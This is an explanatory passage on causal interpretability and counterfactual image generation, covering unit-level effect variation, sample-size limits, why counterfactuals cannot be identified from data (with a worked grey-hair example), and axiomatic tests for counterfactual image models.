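Even if the researcher has understood the mechanism in one unit, it may work differently in another. Suppose she switches on each of three channels in a large number of portraits and measures the change in the brightness of the hair:

| Channel | Effect in half of the units | Effect in the other half | Average effect | Average size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
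| A | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |

She can't tell channel A from channel C by looking at a single portrait from the first half, or from channel B by looking only at the average effect. Influence maps use the average size of the effect, regardless of direction, which separates A from B but not from C. She needs to look at the individual effects and then find out what the portraits in each half have in common. Channel A might lighten dark hair and darken blond hair, for example, so calling it a channel for bright hair would be misleading.

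Testing more units also makes a researcher less likely to miss a cause. In the example with Y := max(V1, V2), suppose V1 and V2 are each 1 in half of the units, independently of each other. Setting V1 to 0 then changes Y only where V1 is 1 and V2 is 0, which is a quarter of the units. A researcher who tests a single unit would probably see no effect, but the chance of seeing none in 20 randomly drawn units is about 0.3 per cent.

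The number of units limits how general a claim can be. If 30 randomly drawn units all show an effect of +1, the share of exceptions in the population is probably below 10 per cent, because if it were 10 per cent, all 30 would show +1 only about 4 per cent of the time. This holds only for the population the units came from. Thirty noise values with one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts, as the blue strawberry in the FLUX.1 experiments showed.

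A trained override must also work on examples outside its training data. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions for the order of names on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. Wu and colleagues criticise the experiment on facts because it trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A search can almost always find a direction that turns one particular answer into another. Such a direction fits the hypothesis "return the answer from the other run", but so would many other directions, and the hypothesis doesn't explain how the model recalls facts.

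### From the model to the world

A generator trained on photographs learns which features occur together, but not necessarily what causes them. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) consider a collection of portraits in which most of the older people are men and most of the younger ones are women. A model trained on it may turn a woman into a man when a user asks it to make her older. The resulting image could be an exact counterfactual for the model even though ageing doesn't change a person's gender.

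Two proven results limit what we can learn about real counterfactuals, meaning how a photograph would have looked if the person had been different. First, photographs and their labels almost never determine the answer. Age and gender could be correlated because age affects gender, because gender affects age, or because of how somebody collected the pictures, and the data alone can't distinguish these explanations. Second, the answer is generally still undetermined even if we also know which features affect which others.

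A simple calculation shows why knowing the causes is not enough. Suppose 20 per cent of young people and 60 per cent of old people in the photographs have grey hair. We also know that age affects hair colour, that hair colour doesn't affect age, and that nothing else influences both. A photograph shows a young woman without grey hair. How likely is it that she would have had grey hair if she had been old? Three different populations fit everything we know:

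| Population | Grey only if old | Grey at any age | Grey only if young | Never grey | Answer for the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 48% | 12% | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 75% |

In each population, 20 per cent have grey hair when young and 60 per cent when old, so all three could have produced the same photographs. The woman belongs to the 80 per cent who are not grey when young. In population 1, 40 of those 80 go grey, so the answer is 50 per cent. Most people would choose this population because grey hair rarely regains its colour, but they know that from experience, not from the photographs.

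A generator could match the photographs perfectly and still work internally like population 3. Replaying the noise that produced one portrait would then give a definite picture of the same person with grey hair. That picture would be an exact answer about the generator, but the 75 per cent probability behind it could be wrong for real people.

Pan and Bareinboim approximate the counterfactual image because the exact one can't be determined. The user names the features she cares about, and the method guarantees that any change in them between the original and the edited image is consistent with the true causal relationships. This can prevent an edit to a person's age from also changing their gender. However, the user has to supply causal knowledge, and the method does not recover the one true picture of the person at an older age.

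### Tests for causal image models

Researchers who build image models to answer questions about the world rarely have a photograph of what would have happened. They often use three tests instead, which *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives from Pearl's axioms for counterfactuals:

| Test | What the researcher does | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Sets a feature to the value it already has | The image stays the same |
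| Effectiveness | Sets a feature to a new value | The new image shows that value |
| Reversibility | Changes a feature, then changes it back | The original image returns |

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures composition and reversibility by absolute pixel differences. The composition test is the same as the first check on recovered noise.

Effectiveness is harder to measure. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that an oracle would ideally judge whether the change succeeded, but in practice researchers use a second model that predicts the feature from the image. That model can share the generator's mistakes. If it estimates age mainly from grey hair, it will give a good score to any picture with more grey hair, even if the face hasn't aged.

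No single test is enough. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of a model that always returns the original image. Such a model scores perfectly on composition and reversibility but can't answer any counterfactual question. Improving effectiveness often lowers the other two scores, so the tests clearly favour one model over another only if it does better on all three.

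A model can score perfectly on all three tests and still have the wrong causes, because the three properties hold in every causal model, whether or not its mechanisms match the world's. A generator that follows any of the three populations in the table can keep each person's noise, change the age as requested and then restore the original picture. To choose between these populations, a researcher needs other evidence, such as photographs of the same people taken decades apart.
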